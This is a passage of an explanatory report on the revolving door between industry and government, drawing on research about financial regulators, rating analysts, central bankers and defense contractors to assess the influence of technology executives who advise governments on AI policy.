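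Uncertainty about an adviser's bias can also weaken the case for letting him decide. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof explain that if the bias depends on facts only he knows, his advice may be more informative than in the standard model, and either letting him decide or keeping the decision can be better. Because the loss from letting him decide grows with the square of the bias, even a modest chance that he is very biased adds a lot to the expected loss. If his bias is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5, the official would lose 0.126 on average by letting him decide, but only 0.083 by guessing.

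### A second adviser

An official who doubts one expert will often ask another. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. If those opposed experts can also answer each other in a long enough debate, the decision maker may learn the whole truth.

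When an adviser who wants lax rules plays down a danger, a second adviser has good reason to correct him if she wants strict rules, but little reason if she wants lax ones too. A shared bias is therefore a problem for bodies like Trump's science council, where nearly all the members are technology executives or investors. The model probably makes such a council look worse than it is, because it treats each expert as knowing everything. A chip designer and an AI model developer know different things, and an official could learn from both even if they shared a bias.

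That assumption also makes opposed advisers look more useful than they often are. A campaign group may well want stricter rules than the companies do, but it can't contradict a claim about an unreleased model it has never seen. EPIC had to sue Schmidt's commission to read its papers. If officials want a real debate, they need to give critics access to the same evidence.

### What officials can find out for themselves

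Officials can learn some things without advisers. Suppose a government testing team can establish only whether the right strictness is in the upper or lower half of the scale. Even this very crude information cuts the official's loss without an adviser from 0.083 to 0.021. An adviser with a bias of 0.2 then can't credibly add anything, because his bias is large compared with the remaining uncertainty. Letting him decide would raise her loss to 0.04, so she should keep the decision.

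A nearly unbiased adviser is still worth having. With a bias of 0.05, he and the testing team together cut her loss to about 0.008, half what it would be with his advice alone. Letting him decide would reduce her loss further, but by much less than before.

This is a good argument for funding institutes like CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, even if their tests are imperfect. But the institutes need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people come from AI companies.

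Hübert, Rezaee and Colner (2021) argue in *Going Into Government* that hiring people from an industry can reduce that industry's influence. They begin with healthcare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, which crashed when it opened in October 2013. Only 1% of the 3.7 million people who tried to register in the first week succeeded. President Obama turned to Todd Park, a technology entrepreneur who was then the government's chief technology officer, to fix the site.

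In Hübert and colleagues' model, a policy has a direction (such as strict or lax) and a quality (how well it works). A government without skilled staff can't produce good policy by itself. An interest group offers to do the work, perhaps by drafting a rule, and in return gets a policy closer to its own wishes. If the government hires one of the group's experts, the government can do more for itself and the group can do less. The group then has to offer a better deal or give up. In their numerical example, the group can pull policy halfway toward its preferred position before the expert leaves, but only about 38% of the way afterward.

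The expert may willingly move to government even if she agrees with the group about everything and the new job pays no better. The resulting policy is somewhat further from the one she prefers, but she also cares whether it works, and the gain in quality can matter more to her. Hübert and colleagues conclude that limits on hiring from industry can leave a government more dependent on industry. They suggest this may be one reason administrations often grant ethics waivers to former lobbyists.

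Hübert and colleagues' argument has two conditions. First, the government must spend money on its own capacity. Otherwise the expert has nothing useful to do there and, in the model, she doesn't go. Second, she must work toward the government's goals and not change them. They assume this to isolate the effect of her skills and make no claim about how often it is true. When they drop the assumption and let her pull the government's goals toward the group's, the public almost always ends up worse off.

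The second condition fits some jobs much better than others. An engineer who designs tests to a minister's specification mostly adds capacity. An adviser who tells a president what AI policy should aim for will almost certainly change the government's goals. Kwak's account of cultural capture suggests that even the engineer may change them a little, through informal contact with colleagues. The argument therefore supports hiring former laboratory researchers as testers more strongly than appointing investors to run policy.

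### Nobody has measured the bias

The numbers in these examples are invented, because nobody has measured b for people who advise governments on AI. *Truthful AI Advisors* tests advisers with known biases, but the advisers are language models and the experimenters chose their biases.

Shareholdings are a poor proxy for b. Hinton kept his shares in an AI company and still wanted strict rules, so his b, if he had one, may well have been negative. A researcher could get a better estimate by giving former executives and independent specialists the same file on an imaginary model, including all its test results, and asking each how strict the rule should be. The average gap would show how much laxer the executives were than the specialists. It wouldn't show which group was right, and advisers who knew the purpose of the study might give more cautious answers than they would give a minister.

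In the model, the adviser knows the right strictness exactly, but nobody knows that about frontier AI. Suppose his estimates are typically off by 0.2 before any bias, and his bias is also 0.2. The official would then lose 0.08 by letting him decide, hardly better than the 0.083 she would lose with no expert. So a government choosing an adviser should ask how accurate his past predictions about AI have been, as well as what he owns.

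Finally, b is the gap between what the adviser wants and what the official wants, and the official's goals may differ from the public's. If a president picks an adviser for sharing his views, the adviser has almost no bias in this sense, and the president can safely trust him. But that doesn't protect the public if both of them want rules that are too lax.

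## What does research on financial regulators show?

Bias is easier to study among financial regulators than among AI advisers because researchers can match records of lawsuits, fines and credit ratings to the careers of the people who produced them. Most of this research is about moves from regulation into industry, because the usual worry is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. There is less evidence on moves in the other direction, such as a technology investor becoming an adviser. Much of that evidence concerns what investors expected from an appointment, which may differ from what the appointee did.

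### Three ways a future job could matter

A bank examiner who hopes a bank will one day hire her at several times her government salary might go easy on banks in general, or do one bank a favor in return for a job. Economists call this the quid pro quo or rent-seeking prediction.

But banks also want to hire people who are good at the work. They can't observe a regulator's ability directly, so she might try to prove it by being strict and winning difficult cases. In that case, the hope of an industry job makes her a better regulator.

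A regulator who may later work for a bank might favor complicated rules, because banks would then pay more for someone who understands the rules. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, call this "regulatory schooling." Zheng, in *The revolving door*, makes a similar argument about officials who enlarge the market for services they will later sell.

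An examiner who is proving her skill can look the same in the data as one who is complicating the rules, because both seem busy and strict. The public gains much more when an examiner catches more fraud than when she makes a rule so complicated that banks need former examiners to explain it.

Officials seem to plan for outside jobs. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found an unusually large number of federal employees with salaries just below the level that triggers restrictions on later work.

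### Lawyers who left the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices US stock markets, and its lawyers often leave for law firms that defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% had left for private law firms by the end of data collection.

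The researchers looked at how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. They didn't count wins because 93% of the cases settled.

SEC lawyers who later joined any law firm collected more money in cases that involved damages, but otherwise did about as well as their colleagues. The differences were clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC, and these lawyers had been tougher than average in enforcing the rules. Moving from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile in how often a firm does this work was associated with 28% higher damages. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely.

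There were two exceptions. Among lawyers bound for the specialist firms, those at the SEC's Washington headquarters had weaker results on criminal proceedings. Washington lawyers have more contact with senior officials, and so more chance to build a network that future employers value. The SEC also collected less money when the defendants' law firms employed more of its former lawyers, which suggests that some lawyers use their influence after they leave. Each exception appeared in only one of the three outcomes, and deHaan and colleagues tested several such situations, so one or two results like these could be chance. The second exception, if real, is relevant to AI because the leading AI companies now employ dozens of former officials.

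A larger problem is that the study covers only what happens after the SEC files a case. An official who wanted to help a company would be safer dropping the investigation early, and the SEC doesn't publish the names of companies it investigated without filing a case. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight made this point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. The researchers checked for this problem indirectly by looking at cases with heavy news coverage, where the SEC had little choice but to act. Lawyers who later joined specialist firms were no softer in those cases, but that reveals little about investigations that were never made public.

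According to an article in ProMarket, law firms that defend companies may be paying former SEC lawyers for their contacts at the agency as well as their skill. SEC lawyers don't join the firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders, even though that work requires similar skills and can be very lucrative. If law firms were paying only for skill, some SEC lawyers should join the shareholders' side too.

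### Do regulators make rules complicated?

Lucca and colleagues collected about 35,000 online résumés of people who had worked for US bank regulators. When an agency issued more severe orders to the banks in a state, more people joined the agency and slightly more left it. A one-standard-deviation rise in enforcement went with a rise in arrivals of about 12% of a standard deviation, and the effect on departures was about a sixth as large. The rise in departures was the opposite of what the researchers would expect if banks rewarded leniency, because fewer regulators should then leave for banks when their agency is strict.

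They consider this consistent with regulatory schooling, since people would join when there is a lot to learn and leave once they can sell what they know. But they admit that the test is somewhat naive, and the number of orders doesn't measure how complicated the rules are. Demand for staff could also explain the pattern, because agencies hire when they are busy, and banks that have just received severe orders need people who can deal with them. That would be true even if no regulator had ever written a rule with a future job in mind.

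The résumés are better evidence that agencies struggle to keep their staff. About 88% of the people who started in bank regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. People with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others. Governments that hire AI specialists will probably have the same trouble, or worse, given what AI companies pay.

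Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang studied regulators more directly, and not only in finance. They found that regulators who move between government and business oversee more rules, and more complex ones, and issue more enforcement actions than those who don't move. This is fairly good evidence that they aren't generally lenient. It doesn't show that they made the rules complex, because companies may prefer to recruit from the offices with the most complex rules.

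Brezis and Cariolle followed moves between government and the 20 largest diversified US banks. They found that officials with the most "bureaucratic capital", roughly the knowledge and connections built up in office, were more likely to join one of the top five banks. They argue that the revolving door therefore gives the largest firms more influence than their competitors, an effect that would not show up in a measure of officials' strictness alone.

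### Companies that hire former regulators

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied what happened to financial companies that hired people from the Federal Reserve, the SEC and similar agencies between 2001 and 2015. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites their finding that 31% of 994 listed financial firms had at least one former regulator on the board or in senior management.

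On the day a company announced such a hire, its shares rose an average of 0.6% more than its industry's. Investors may have expected favors from the regulator, or they may have expected the company to be better run. Shive and Forster favor the second explanation because the companies became safer. In the following quarter, company-specific swings in their share prices fell by about 7.5% of the average level. They also borrowed less. None of this happened when companies hired executives without regulatory experience, or people from an agency that didn't regulate them.

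The researchers found little sign that regulators took fewer actions or imposed lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. They could see only public actions, so they concluded that if officials are trading favors for jobs, "it is not flagrant." Bank supervisors do much of their work in private, where a favor would be harder to detect.

The hires may not have made the companies safer, either. A company that has already decided to take fewer risks, perhaps because its regulator insisted, might hire a former regulator to carry out the plan.

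### Why two studies of rating analysts disagree

Credit-rating agencies are private companies that judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Their analysts face a temptation similar to that of officials, because they often go to work for companies whose debt they have rated. They are easier to study than officials, since later events show whether a rating was too generous.

In *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found that credit rating analysts favored their future employers. The researchers compared each analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same company. Before an analyst changed jobs, his ratings of the future employer rose relative to the other agencies' ratings and became less informative about the company's credit quality. His ratings of other companies showed no such change.

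Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. She studied 245 Moody's analysts who issued 24,406 ratings of securitized debt, such as bundles of mortgages, between 2000 and 2009. She measured their accuracy by how much Moody's later had to correct each rating. A separate team made the corrections, so analysts couldn't hide their own mistakes. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than average were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank. Giving generous ratings didn't improve their overall chances.

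Both findings can be true because the studies measure different things. Suppose an analyst rates 18 of 20 deals correctly but is too generous on the other two, which come from the bank that later hires her. Her overall record suggests that the bank hired her for her skill, even though she favored it in those two ratings. Kempf also found that analysts who were generous on a particular bank's deals were more likely to end up at that bank.

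In an earlier version of the paper, Kempf suggests that the same distinction explains why research on the revolving door seems inconsistent. Studies that include everyone who moves, such as the two on SEC lawyers and bank regulators, tend to find good effects or none, while studies of people who had dealt directly with their future employer tend to find favoritism. The pattern also appears among patent examiners, who granted 10% to 16% more patents to firms that later hired them, according to Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?*.

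For the analysts, the good effect was probably larger, because they were almost four times as likely to be hired by a bank whose deals they weren't rating. Officials also often change fields. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes a study of 495 people who left government for large listed companies. Only 128 of them stayed in the same sector.

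AI is different because only a handful of companies build frontier models. An official who tests those models or negotiates contracts for them will soon have dealt with nearly every likely future employer. For people in jobs like Emil Michael's, the studies that found favoritism are therefore a better guide than those that found strictness.

### Bankers who become central bankers

The best evidence that policymakers' industry careers predict their later policies comes from central banks. In *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics*, Adolph (2013) studied dozens of them in rich and poor countries. Some of the people who set interest rates had worked for private financial firms, and others had been civil servants or academics. Adolph found that inflation was lower where central bank boards had many former financiers.

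*Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* offers two explanations. One is that people absorb beliefs about good policy from their profession, which is much like Kwak's cultural capture. The other is that central bankers want jobs in finance later and set policy to please potential employers. These explanations are hard to separate because, the book also shows, people who worked in a sector before joining a central bank tend to return to it. An earlier job in finance is therefore a sign of both what someone believes and whom they hope to work for. The same is true of a venture capitalist's position at his firm if he keeps it while advising a president.

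Lenders generally like low inflation because inflation reduces the real value of what borrowers owe them. But the law requires most central banks to keep inflation low, so a board that does so may also be serving the public. The finding shows that careers predict policy, but not whether the industry captured anyone.

Governments also choose who sits on these boards. A government that already wants low inflation has good reason to appoint bankers, and it might have achieved low inflation with other appointees too. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues) found that appointments of central bank governors have become more politically motivated since the 1980s, especially after reforms meant to protect central banks from politicians.

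### Geithner's connections

In November 2008, during the financial crisis, president-elect Barack Obama chose Timothy Geithner as his Treasury secretary. Geithner was head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where he had come to know many bankers. In *The value of connections in turbulent times*, Acemoglu, Johnson, Kwak and colleagues (2016) studied how the news affected the share prices of financial firms he had ties to.

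In an early draft, Acemoglu and colleagues measured a firm's ties to Geithner in three ways: whether it had its headquarters in New York, whether its executives had met him in 2007 or 2008, and whether they had served with him on nonprofit boards. All three measures gave similar results.

The researchers calculated abnormal returns, meaning share-price movements beyond those predicted by the wider market. In the published version, the connected firms' abnormal returns were about 6% after one full day of trading and about 12% after ten. When news broke that problems with Geithner's taxes might cost him the post, the same firms' abnormal returns were negative. The reversal makes coincidence less likely, because something else would have had to raise and then lower the same shares at the right times.

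A gain of 12% is very large for an appointment, but it measures what investors expected, and they may have been wrong. Even if they were right, a share price reflects an average over the possible outcomes. If investors thought there was a one-in-five chance that Geithner would make a decision that raised a bank's value by 60%, the bank's shares would rise by 12% at once, even though there was an 80% chance that he would never make that decision.

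Even without expecting favors, investors may have thought that Geithner understood the big New York banks and would handle their troubles competently, which would help those banks more than others. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest in a 2013 working paper that he might rely on the advice of a small network of financial executives during the crisis. An official can rely on such advice in good faith, as Sacks may have done when he listened to Jensen Huang.

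To find out whether favors followed, researchers would have to compare Geithner's later decisions about connected banks with his decisions about similar banks he had no ties to. A share price from November 2008 can't contain that information. (The same caution applies to share-price studies of defense appointees.)

Geithner's case also differs from those of the AI advisers because he had been an official, not a banker. It shows that investors care about personal connections even when nobody has moved between industry and government. The published study's conclusion applies only to acute crises in which officials have unusual discretion. The comparison with AI policy is plausible because a few officials had considerable discretion in 2025 and 2026, for example over chip exports.

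### Bankers who supervise banks

The closest match in finance to a technology executive in government is a banker who becomes a bank supervisor. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2026), in *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, collected the career histories of 185 executives who ran national supervisors in ten European countries between 2002 and 2019. Almost 40% had worked in finance, and about a quarter had been managers in the industry.

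When supervisors announced that they had appointed someone from finance, the shares of the banks they oversaw barely moved, based on 52 announcements. The exception was 19 appointments of people who had once worked for one of the listed banks in the sample. Their former employers' shares rose by about 0.8% over two days, but the gain had disappeared by the end of the week.

Colonnello and colleagues think that investors briefly expected a former employee to favor his old bank. Competing banks lost value around the same announcements, which supports this view because a supervisor who was merely more competent should not have hurt them. But the sample has only 19 appointments, and the result has weakened over time. Their 2022 draft reported a more favorable effect for appointees from finance in general.

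They also looked at the banks themselves, which is more useful than looking at investors' hopes. They found no reliable link between the share of supervisors from finance and how fast banks grew or how much capital they held as a cushion against losses. They found weak evidence that banks held a little less capital where more supervisors had been managers in finance. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real effect in either direction.

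The researchers also followed 41 supervisors from finance after they left office. More than half returned to private finance, but only one went back to the same bank. So a rule that only stopped people from returning to their old employer would have affected almost none of them.

The SEC study includes a small test of whether coming from the private sector affects the decisions people make in government. deHaan and colleagues knew the lawyer's previous employer for 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, and in 141 of these the lawyer had come from a private law firm. Those lawyers did no better or worse against companies than the others. This is reassuring about people who apply existing law under supervision, but less so about someone who helps a president decide what the law should be.

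### People who move are different

All these comparisons could mislead because careers aren't assigned at random. The tough SEC lawyers who went to specialist firms may have been tough because they were very able, and the firms may have hired them for that ability. If so, the prospect of a job didn't make them work harder. deHaan and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for each lawyer's education, experience and likelihood of leaving, and the results held up, although a law degree from a famous university is a crude measure of skill in court.

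They also point out that the SEC got the tougher results either way. That is true, but the reason matters to a government thinking of restricting such moves. A ban would make lawyers work less hard if they work hard because they want a job at a law firm, but if they are simply able people, it would mainly make them harder to recruit.

Kempf uses a better method, comparing analysts with themselves. She looked at periods when banks suddenly wanted more staff, and at analysts whose contemporaries at Moody's had just left for banks. In both situations, an analyst's chance of getting a bank job rose, though the analyst's ability presumably hadn't changed. A one-standard-deviation rise in that chance improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. This is the strongest evidence in finance that hoping for an industry job can make people do better work.

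Comparing people who leave with people who stay has another weakness, which more data wouldn't fix. If all ten lawyers at an agency went easy on companies because they hoped for jobs there, and three were hired, those three would have been no softer than the seven who stayed. A researcher would find no effect, even though the prospect of a job had influenced all ten. The comparison would also miss the effect if all ten had worked harder in the hope of being hired.

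The main difficulty in studying people who move from industry into government is that they may have been appointed because of their views. Two older studies, which deHaan and colleagues cite, found that members of the US Federal Communications Commission with industry experience were friendlier to the industry. Dal Bó objected that the effect of their careers was hard to separate from that of their party, since presidents appoint people who share their politics. The same problem arises with Sacks, whom Trump presumably chose partly because they agreed about regulation.

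Bankers who become supervisors are probably unusual. Many of them take a pay cut, and they may care more about public service than the colleagues they leave behind. Findings about them may not apply to an adviser who takes a government role only if he can keep his job at an investment firm.

Government testing institutes could avoid some of these problems. They employ people from several AI companies alongside people who have never worked for one. If managers assigned staff to models at random and had two people judge each set of test results separately, they could learn whether former employees go easier on their old company or harder on its rivals. A clear answer would take many tests because the staffs are small. The method wouldn't work for a president's AI adviser, since there is only one at a time and the president chooses who it is.

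## What does research on defense officials and contractors show?

Pentagon officials buy from companies, whereas financial regulators mostly supervise them. This makes favoritism somewhat easier to look for in defense, because researchers can see who won a contract and what the government ended up paying. Research on defense also provides more evidence about people who move from industry into government, as former technology executives do.

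### How far defense resembles AI

The government is often the only customer for a weapon, and few companies can build one. Luechinger and Moser (2012), in *The Value of the Revolving Door*, cite work by the economist William Rogerson on how this affects competition. Companies often compete to develop a weapon, but the winner typically becomes the sole supplier, which brings extra profits. One early decision by an official can therefore be worth a great deal. Outsiders have trouble judging whether the decision was sensible because much of the relevant knowledge is secret or belongs to the contractors.

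Frontier AI also has few suppliers, and they know far more about their models than officials do. But AI companies sell mostly to businesses and the public, so they can refuse a military contract more easily than a missile maker can, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. They may also gain more from a lenient rule on testing or exports than from a contract, and such a favor wouldn't appear in purchasing records. Defense research is therefore a better guide to how governments buy AI than to how they regulate it.

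### How many officials move

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has twice matched the Defense Department's personnel records with tax records to find out who went to work for contractors. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008) covers the 52 companies that each won more than $500 million from the department in 2005, and its *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) covers 14 of the largest contractors in 2019. Both reports focus mainly on senior officials, such as generals, and on acquisition officials, who run weapons programs or award contracts.

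| | 2006 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors reviewed | 52 | 14 |
| Employees who had left the department in the past six years | 86,181 | 37,032 |
| Former senior and acquisition officials hired in the past three years | 2,435 | 1,718 |
| Senior officials among them | 414 | 102 |

GAO looked at far fewer companies for 2019, so the lower totals that year don't show that fewer people were moving to contractors. At Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics, which appear in both reports, the combined number of former senior and acquisition officials rose from 688 to 829. But the number of such officials leaving the Defense Department had nearly tripled, so these companies were hiring a smaller share of them.

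For the 2008 report, GAO also asked contractors what a random sample of 125 of these people were working on. It estimated that at least 422 of the former officials could have been working on contracts their old agency was responsible for, and at least nine on contracts they had overseen or made decisions about. GAO didn't repeat this estimate in 2021.

Even the nine may have done nothing wrong. The law lets former officials work on such contracts after a cooling-off period, or sooner if they work behind the scenes without representing the company to their old agency. The contractors gave explanations of this kind for everyone in the sample. GAO said it had found no violations, but it also said it hadn't designed the survey to find any, and the companies were reporting on their own conduct.

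GAO's findings on compliance were mixed. The department's ethics offices had become good at issuing letters explaining what departing officials may do, and all eight weapons makers that answered the 2021 survey said they asked recruits about restrictions. But no law required the companies to keep a list of the former officials they employed, and their counts were too low. In 2008 they identified 1,263 former senior and acquisition officials, about half the number GAO found in tax records. In 2021 ten contractors identified 816, while GAO found 1,149.

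The Pentagon's inspector general doesn't track how many violations people allege or how many it confirms, so the fact that GAO's 2021 report mentions only a handful of known cases over the previous decade is weak evidence that violations are rare. In one of those cases, a product manager at the Defense Digital Service was looking for a job in 2017 at Amazon, among other companies, while working on a large cloud computing contract. The inspector general found that he had failed to disclose the job talks and had made false statements about them. The Justice Department declined to prosecute.

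None of these counts measures influence. A former contracting officer who now works in a contractor's accounts department would count as much as Darleen Druyun, an Air Force procurement official who negotiated jobs at Boeing for herself, her daughter and her son-in-law while the company was seeking a $20 billion contract to lease tanker aircraft to the Air Force. Druyun went to prison, Boeing paid $615 million, and the government canceled the lease. GAO also counted only moves from government to contractors, so its figures leave out people like Emil Michael.

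### What investors expect from a Pentagon appointment

Luechinger and Moser studied moves into the Defense Department as well as out of it. They started with all 383 people whom presidents from George H. W. Bush to Barack Obama chose for Defense Department posts that need Senate confirmation. Private companies, including law and consulting firms, accounted for about 21% of the positions these people held in the two years before an appointment, and about 28% of those they took in the two years after leaving.

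The researchers then looked for appointees with recent ties to a publicly traded company, as directors, advisory board members, executives or other employees. They searched more than 7,000 documents for the date each appointment became public. They dropped dates when the company also released other important news, such as its earnings, which left 85 announcements involving 58 people and 72 companies.

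The companies' abnormal returns averaged 0.82% on the day an appointment was announced and 0.84% over that day and the next. For a company worth $10 billion, that is more than $80 million. Appointments that the press hadn't predicted produced a larger two-day gain, of 1.40%. The gain was also larger for the most powerful posts, such as secretary of defense or head of purchasing.

When companies hired people who had recently left these posts, the abnormal returns were similar, at 0.79% on the first day and 1.05% over two days. But this result is statistically weaker and depends more on a few extreme cases.

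Luechinger and Moser checked the result for inward moves in several ways:

- They removed the largest gains and losses, which reduced the two-day average to 0.58% but didn't eliminate it.
- They compared each company with its industry as well as with the whole market. The two-day gain was still 0.71%, so investors weren't simply expecting a Pentagon that would be kinder to every contractor.
- They repeated the calculation for dates 30 to 150 trading days before each announcement and found almost nothing.
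- They looked separately at 19 cases in which the appointee had already left the company. The first-day gain was 0.93%, so investors weren't just glad to see an executive go.

They also looked at 13 cases in which a nominee withdrew or an appointee died. The companies' shares fell by an average of 0.93% over two days, as one would expect if investors valued the connection, but with so few cases the drop could easily be due to chance.

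The published article, *The value of the revolving door* (2014), adds that the shares of close competitors didn't move when an appointment became public. It also reports that companies with connections to appointees sold more to the government, which suggests that investors were right to expect some benefit.

Later research is consistent with this. Koch, Luechinger and Moser (2024), in *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door*, studied executives and directors who joined Donald Trump's first-term cabinet or Joe Biden's cabinet. They used betting markets to measure how strongly people already expected each nomination. Share prices rose strongly at the nominees' companies and fell modestly at those of the runners-up.

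An older study by Fisman and colleagues, which Luechinger and Moser cite, found no such effect. Shares of companies with ties to Vice President Dick Cheney, a former chief executive of the oil services company Halliburton, didn't react significantly to news about his health and career. But reporters watched Cheney closely, and an assistant secretary of the Navy can probably do a favor with much less risk of publicity.

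### Favors or better buying?

A former executive's knowledge of his old company's products could also explain the gains, though Luechinger and Moser say it is "hard to think of other reasons" than conflicts of interest. He might know, for example, that the company's radar is more reliable than its competitor's. If he buys it, the company's shares should rise, but the armed forces also get a better radar. An increase in sales would look the same whether he was returning a favor or making a good purchase.

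Inside knowledge could also hurt the company, because an official who knows what the radar costs to make can bargain harder. Shares rose on average, so investors evidently didn't expect much of that. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to compare the price and performance of connected companies' products with those of other companies' products. Luechinger and Moser accept that their results don't measure the benefits of appointing people from industry.

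The individual cases in this research are also hard to interpret. John Deutch had served on the advisory board of Martin Marietta, a weapons maker. As a Pentagon official, he approved a rule, first proposed by the company's head, that let the department pay part of the cost of contractors' mergers. He later approved Martin Marietta's own merger with Lockheed, which eventually cost the department more than $1 billion. These decisions look like favoritism, but another official might have made the same ones, because the Pentagon was encouraging contractors to merge as its budget shrank after the Cold War.

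Thomas White wanted the Army to privatize the utilities on its bases, both as an executive at the energy company Enron and later as secretary of the Army. He may have been helping Enron or acting on an old conviction. The same doubt arises with David Sacks, and share prices would do little to resolve it because most of the AI companies he kept stakes in were private.

### What happens to contracts

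The largest study of contracts and former officials, Logan Emery and Mara Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, covers moves from government to industry. It traces 420,153 people in top jobs at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018 and matches them with contracts from 187 federal agencies. More of the former officials came from the Defense Department than from any other agency.

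Emery and Faccio reasoned that contracts should come before the hire if officials were trading them for jobs, and afterward if firms wanted the officials' knowledge or contacts. They found some of both. When a firm appointed someone who had left an agency within the past two years, it was 75% more likely to get a contract from that agency in the year before the appointment, and 82% more likely in the year after, than it had been three or more years before the appointment.

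They doubt that the earlier rise reflects favors, because a firm might hire an official to help carry out a contract it has just won. They also found no such rise before firms hired presidential appointees, who have the most power to grant favors. That test would have missed Druyun, who was a career official. Their evidence makes it unlikely that most hires are rewards, but a few corrupt ones could easily go undetected in a sample this large.

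More worryingly, firms with an official who had recently left government negotiated a higher price on 2.10% of their contracts, compared with 0.86% for firms without one. Their average increase was also larger, at 238% of the original value compared with 188%. Firms whose former officials had left government longer ago showed no such pattern, which suggests that up-to-date knowledge or contacts explain the difference.

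Emery and Faccio suggest a possible explanation in a summary of their work, *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025). A firm can bid low to win a contract and ask for more money later, and someone who knows the agency's procedures and decision-makers would be very useful for that. The contracts' complexity doesn't seem to explain the increases, because they were concentrated in fixed-price ones, which agencies tend to use for simpler purchases.

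The estimated extra cost to the government over the period is $27.5 billion, or about 3.4% of the contracts' original value. This assumes that the hires caused the whole difference. Prices can also rise because an agency orders more than it first planned, in which case it gets something for the extra money. Firms also choose when to hire former officials, so selection could explain some of the difference. Still, an agency buying AI would be wise to scrutinize a low opening bid from a company that has just hired one of the agency's managers.

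Knowledge from inside an agency can also damage competition directly. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) describes a dispute over a Navy contract for ship maintenance services, which it values at $354 million in *Booz Allen Gets Its Hand Caught in the Revolving Door* and $372 million in *The Bunker*. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton won the contract from Serco, the incumbent. Serco complained to GAO, which concluded that Booz Allen had improperly used information from two Navy officers who had just retired. An official's expertise is valuable to a new employer partly because competitors don't have it, but some of it, such as a competitor's prices, is information the employer shouldn't have.

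The evidence from outside the United States is thinner and mostly isn't about defense. In a study covering 29 years, Luechinger and Moser (2020) found positive abnormal returns when companies hired former European commissioners. In *Political Connections and Misallocation of Procurement Contracts*, Brugués, Brugués and Giambra (2018) matched the owners of private firms in Ecuador with the names of officials. Connected firms were more likely to win contracts that officials could award at their discretion. Governments may well buy frontier AI through such contracts, since an official who needs the best available model has only a few companies to choose from.

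### The Defense Policy Board

Most of this research concerns full-time officials. The Defense Policy Board is a better comparison for part-time advisers such as Sacks and Clifford. Like the Defense Innovation Board, which Schmidt later chaired, it is an advisory committee. In 2003 the Policy Board had 30 members and met regularly with Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary. The Los Angeles Times' *Consulting and Policy Overlap* reported that its meetings were classified and members could see top-secret intelligence.

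The Center for Public Integrity's *Advisors of influence* (2003) found that at least nine of the 30 members of the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board had ties to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defense contracts over the previous two years. Four members were registered lobbyists, and one of them represented two of the three largest contractors. Members disclosed their business interests to the Pentagon every year, on forms that the public couldn't see.

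The $76 billion doesn't measure the board's influence, because the companies included Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which would have won enormous contracts whoever sat on the board. The number of lobbyists is more troubling, because lobbyists are paid to influence government decisions.

The board's chairman, Richard Perle, had been an assistant secretary of defense. He sat on the boards of several defense contractors and was a leading figure in Trireme Partners, a venture capital fund for investments in defense and homeland security. According to *Richard Perle's Corporate Adventures* in The Nation, his position became untenable when the New York Times reported that the telecommunications company Global Crossing was paying him to lobby the Pentagon. He resigned as chairman on March 27, 2003, but remained a member.

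That November the Pentagon's inspector general cleared Perle of misconduct. The finding covered whether he had broken the rules, not whether the department should have let a defense investor lead the board. An investor in that position could benefit without influencing policy, because hearing the Pentagon's secret plans would give him a good idea of what it will want to buy.

In December 2003, Democracy Now!'s *It Really Is Unclear Where The Air Force Begins And Boeing Ends* relayed a Financial Times report that Boeing had developed ties with at least six board members while it was trying to win the tanker contract. Boeing had also put millions of dollars into investment funds, including one that Perle ran. These ties show that Boeing hoped for influence, but showing that it gained any would require evidence that the board's advice changed in Boeing's favor.

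The scandal didn't end the practice of appointing such advisers. Congress later created a 20-member panel to give an independent view of the Pentagon's four-year plan, which shapes its spending on weapons. UPI (2010) reported a USA Today analysis showing that 11 of the 20 worked for defense contractors as employees, consultants or directors. Defense Secretary Robert Gates appointed 12 of the panelists. The leaders of the congressional armed services committees chose the other eight, according to the trade publication Aerospace Manufacturing and Design.

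Some overlap is hard to avoid because many people who understand military planning have worked for contractors. But up to 21 members of the Defense Policy Board had no known ties to contractors, and neither did nine members of the 2010 panel. They could at least question colleagues with commercial interests, whereas almost nobody on Trump's science council has that independence.

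## Which rules limit the risk, and do they work?

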